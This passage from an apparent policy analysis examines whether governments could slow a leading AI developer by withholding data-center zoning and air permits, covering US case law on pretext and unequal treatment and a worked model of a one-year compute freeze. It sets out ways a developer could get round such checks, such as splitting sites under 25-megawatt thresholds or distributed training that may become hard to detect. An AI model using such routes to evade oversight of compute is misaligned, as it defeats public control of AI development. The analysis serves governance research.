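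A developer may also be able to avoid some restrictions by building smaller sites. Forty data centers of just under 25 megawatts each would together draw almost a gigawatt, and none would fall under the Ohio bans that start at 25 megawatts. Training one model across many sites is difficult because the computers have to exchange so much data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods that need less communication, but finds it unclear whether they can keep up with the largest conventional training runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have used such methods across continents to train models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the leading models have. The paper warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if the methods continue to improve. For now, a company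 would more likely link a few large campuses than dozens of small ones, but even that would make any single refusal less damaging.

### Divided authority and legal purpose

In the United States, local officials have the most discretion over data centers, but the federal government is the most likely to worry about a leading AI developer. It can't order a county to refuse a rezoning, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress can't force local officials to carry out a federal program. The federal government could instead withhold the few permits it controls or offer money to counties that cooperate. A governor has more power, as the pauses in New York and Texas show, but only within one state.

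Local bodies also have their own aims. A county that objects to noise will usually object to every data center, whoever uses it, and one that wants the tax revenue has little reason to reject a developer that worries the federal government. Countries where ministers can decide planning applications themselves avoid much of this problem, though a company can still build or rent data centers abroad.

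Zoning, water and air-quality laws also generally don't let officials refuse a project on the grounds that powerful AI may be dangerous. Officials who refused for that reason would have to give a different one, and the company could argue that the stated reason was a pretext.

How well that argument would work depends on which government body is involved. A federal agency has to give its real reason for a decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived it. A federal agency that denied a wetlands permit to slow AI research would risk the same outcome, particularly if officials had discussed their real purpose in emails.

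Courts are cautious about questioning the motives of elected bodies. California once halted approvals of new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law reserved nuclear safety to the federal government, but the state said its concern was economic. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) and declined to search for a hidden motive. A county board that rejected a rezoning, citing noise, would probably win too, even if some members' real concern was AI. A state air agency would have a much harder time defending its refusal to permit a plant that met every emission standard.

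A government that singles out one company could also face a lawsuit over unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village had demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner in return for a water connection, but only 15 feet from others. The Supreme Court held that even a single owner can sue over unequal treatment that has no rational basis. An AI developer could make the same claim if a county refused its campus but approved a rival's similar one nearby, although the county would win if it had a plausible reason for the difference.

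Zoning is also supposed to regulate how people use land, regardless of who they are. New York's highest court applied this principle in *Dexter v. Town Board of Gates* (1975), when it rejected a condition that limited a rezoning to the supermarket chain Wegmans. A town would have similar trouble defending a rule that allowed data centers for every AI developer except one. It also couldn't easily approve a building on condition that nobody trained a large model there, because permit conditions normally have to address the effects of the land use.

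A legislature could solve the problem of pretext by making AI risk a lawful ground for refusing to approve a data center. But if it had the votes for that, it could probably limit the training of large models directly, which would also cover training on rented computers or in existing buildings.

The federal government has a quicker tool than these approvals in export controls, which it used on June 12, 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The order didn't take away any of Anthropic's computers. It also raised its own questions of legal purpose, and a Harvard Law Review essay considers whether export law was a strained fit.

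### Permitting delays and the pace of AI progress

How much a government gains from a delay depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks with access to internal data, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

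If AI progress doubles in speed, a developer waiting six months for an air permit misses as much progress as it once would have in a year. Each month of delay therefore sets a developer back further, which makes withholding approvals a stronger threat. But the government's own procedures also lag further behind the technology. During a rezoning that takes 12 to 24 months, AI would advance as much as it used to in two to four years, so a government that waits for signs of danger before it starts the process may finish too late.

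Existing computers also become more useful during a delay. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, or about 3.6-fold over a six-month permit delay. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

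These falls in price overstate what a company without new chips would gain, because some of the savings come from cheaper hardware and some may come from companies cutting their profit margins. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows, from about 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A developer that couldn't expand could still use much of the improvement to serve more customers with its existing computers.

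### A one-year freeze

A simple example shows how much progress a developer might lose if a government managed to stop all its growth for a year. The example depends on these assumptions:

- The freeze starts at once and is complete. The developer keeps its present computers but can't add, rent or upgrade any.
- Without the freeze, its computing power would quadruple in the year, like Anthropic's spending.
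- It divides its computers between training, research and customers in the same proportions throughout.
- At the earlier pace of progress, better methods alone are worth 3.5 times as much computing power each year. This is the estimate of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.
- A model's capability depends on training computing multiplied by the gain from better methods, and each equal multiplication counts as equal progress.

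In a normal year at the earlier pace, the developer gains a factor of 4 × 3.5, or 14. In a frozen year it gains only a factor of 3.5. Each doubling counts as the same amount of progress, so the frozen year is worth 12 × log 3.5 ÷ log 14, or about 5.7 months of normal progress. The developer finishes the year about 6.3 months behind its own schedule.

If AI has doubled the pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, and all of the acceleration comes from better methods, then a year now brings two earlier years' progress, a gain of 14 × 14 = 196 times. New computers still supply a factor of 4, so better methods must supply the other factor of 49. A frozen developer gets only the 49, which equals 17.7 months of progress at the earlier pace instead of 24. It is therefore 6.3 months behind at the earlier pace, or 3.2 months at the doubled pace.

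Both calculations assume that research continues as before, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45. In the example, research computing would also have quadrupled, so by the end of the frozen year it is a quarter of the planned amount. With the same labor, the formula puts software progress at 54% of the planned rate by then, and at about 74% on average over the year. The table's rows with fewer experiments include this loss.

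| Case | Gain from methods | Total gain | Progress, in months at the earlier pace | Months behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace, no freeze | 3.5× | 14× | 12 | 0 |
| Earlier pace, freeze | 3.5× | 3.5× | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Earlier pace, freeze with fewer experiments | 2.5× | 2.5× | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Doubled pace, no freeze | 49× | 196× | 24 | 0 |
| Doubled pace, freeze | 49× | 49× | 17.7 | 3.2 |
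| Doubled pace, freeze with fewer experiments | 18× | 18× | 13.2 | 5.4 |

A complete one-year freeze therefore delays the developer by roughly three to eight months. At the doubled pace, a developer under the freeze runs fewer experiments but still improves its models slightly more in that year than an unrestricted developer did in a year at the earlier pace.

How much a developer would slow down if it couldn't add computing power depends heavily on how fast AI methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that methods become 3 to 60 times more efficient each year. The developer would keep about 44% of its normal progress at the low estimate and about 75% at the high one. Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict AI research itself to restrain progress for more than a few months.

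The freeze would do more damage if computing power is the main limit on research. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, better methods come only from experiments that need computers, so halving the growth in computing power also halves, in the long run, the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. They applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. They project that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continues. Under this model, a permanent freeze would eventually stop progress, though existing computers could still produce improvements for some time.

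The model assumes that extra research labor, including labor from AI, can't make up for a lack of computers. METR's findings make that assumption harder to accept. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress would take about a tenfold increase in what researchers get done, and Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, the frozen developer's researchers would need to get about three times as much done as planned to make up for the computers it lacked at the end of the year. That is a lot to gain in one year, but AI may already have increased their output by more than that.

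Tadepalli nevertheless thinks computing power explains more of the acceleration. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more computers for experiments. Accounting for those computers reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, which Tadepalli argues is a reason to favor rules that restrict research computing. Land and air permits are poorly suited to this because they apply to a whole building and can't limit how much of it the company uses for research.

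The company can also shift computers from serving customers to research. If it uses 20% of them for research and training and 80% for customers, it can quadruple the research share by giving up three-quarters of its customer capacity. It would then lose a lot of revenue but little or no research progress in the year. A government that hoped to slow dangerous research might mainly reduce the public's access to the company's existing models.

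Rivals would keep growing during a freeze. OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year, according to Epoch AI. If a company blocked from expanding started with the same computing power as a rival that grew at this rate, it would have a third as much as the rival a year later. A freeze can therefore end one developer's lead while doing little to slow AI as a whole, so it would satisfy a government only if its concern was that developer's conduct rather than the technology.

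### Governments that rely on the developer

Even a government with the legal means may not want to use them against a company whose models it needs. When the Justice Department backed xAI in the Southaven case, it relied on a Pentagon declaration about the military's use of Grok. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reports that the declaration described Grok as one of only four leading models able to support national security work across classified networks. With so few suppliers, holding one back leaves the military with fewer alternatives and gives the others more bargaining power.

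If the government refused new sites, the models it uses would keep running. But a freeze is meant to slow improvement, and the declaration also raised the need to keep improving Grok. The government might be able to protect its own access to computing power through the Defense Production Act, but it would still have to accept the risk that foreign rivals improve faster.

Donald Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases because he feared losing the American lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The later version explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. His administration still put Anthropic's two models under export controls soon afterwards. Dependence and competition make a government reluctant to restrain a developer, but a specific security concern can outweigh them.

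Barnett expects the reluctance to grow as companies, armed forces and individuals come to depend on AI, and as AI companies gain money and political influence. The paper describes dependence as difficult to reverse, more so than company influence. It recommends preparing early because nobody knows when restraint will become impossible. Land and air approvals add another reason to start early. A refusal takes a long time to have an effect, and by then the government's own agencies may depend on the company much more.

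County boards are less exposed to this pressure because they don't run classified networks. But when they refuse a data center, it is usually to protect land, water and quiet, so a developer that can meet those concerns, or find a county that doesn't share them, can still build.
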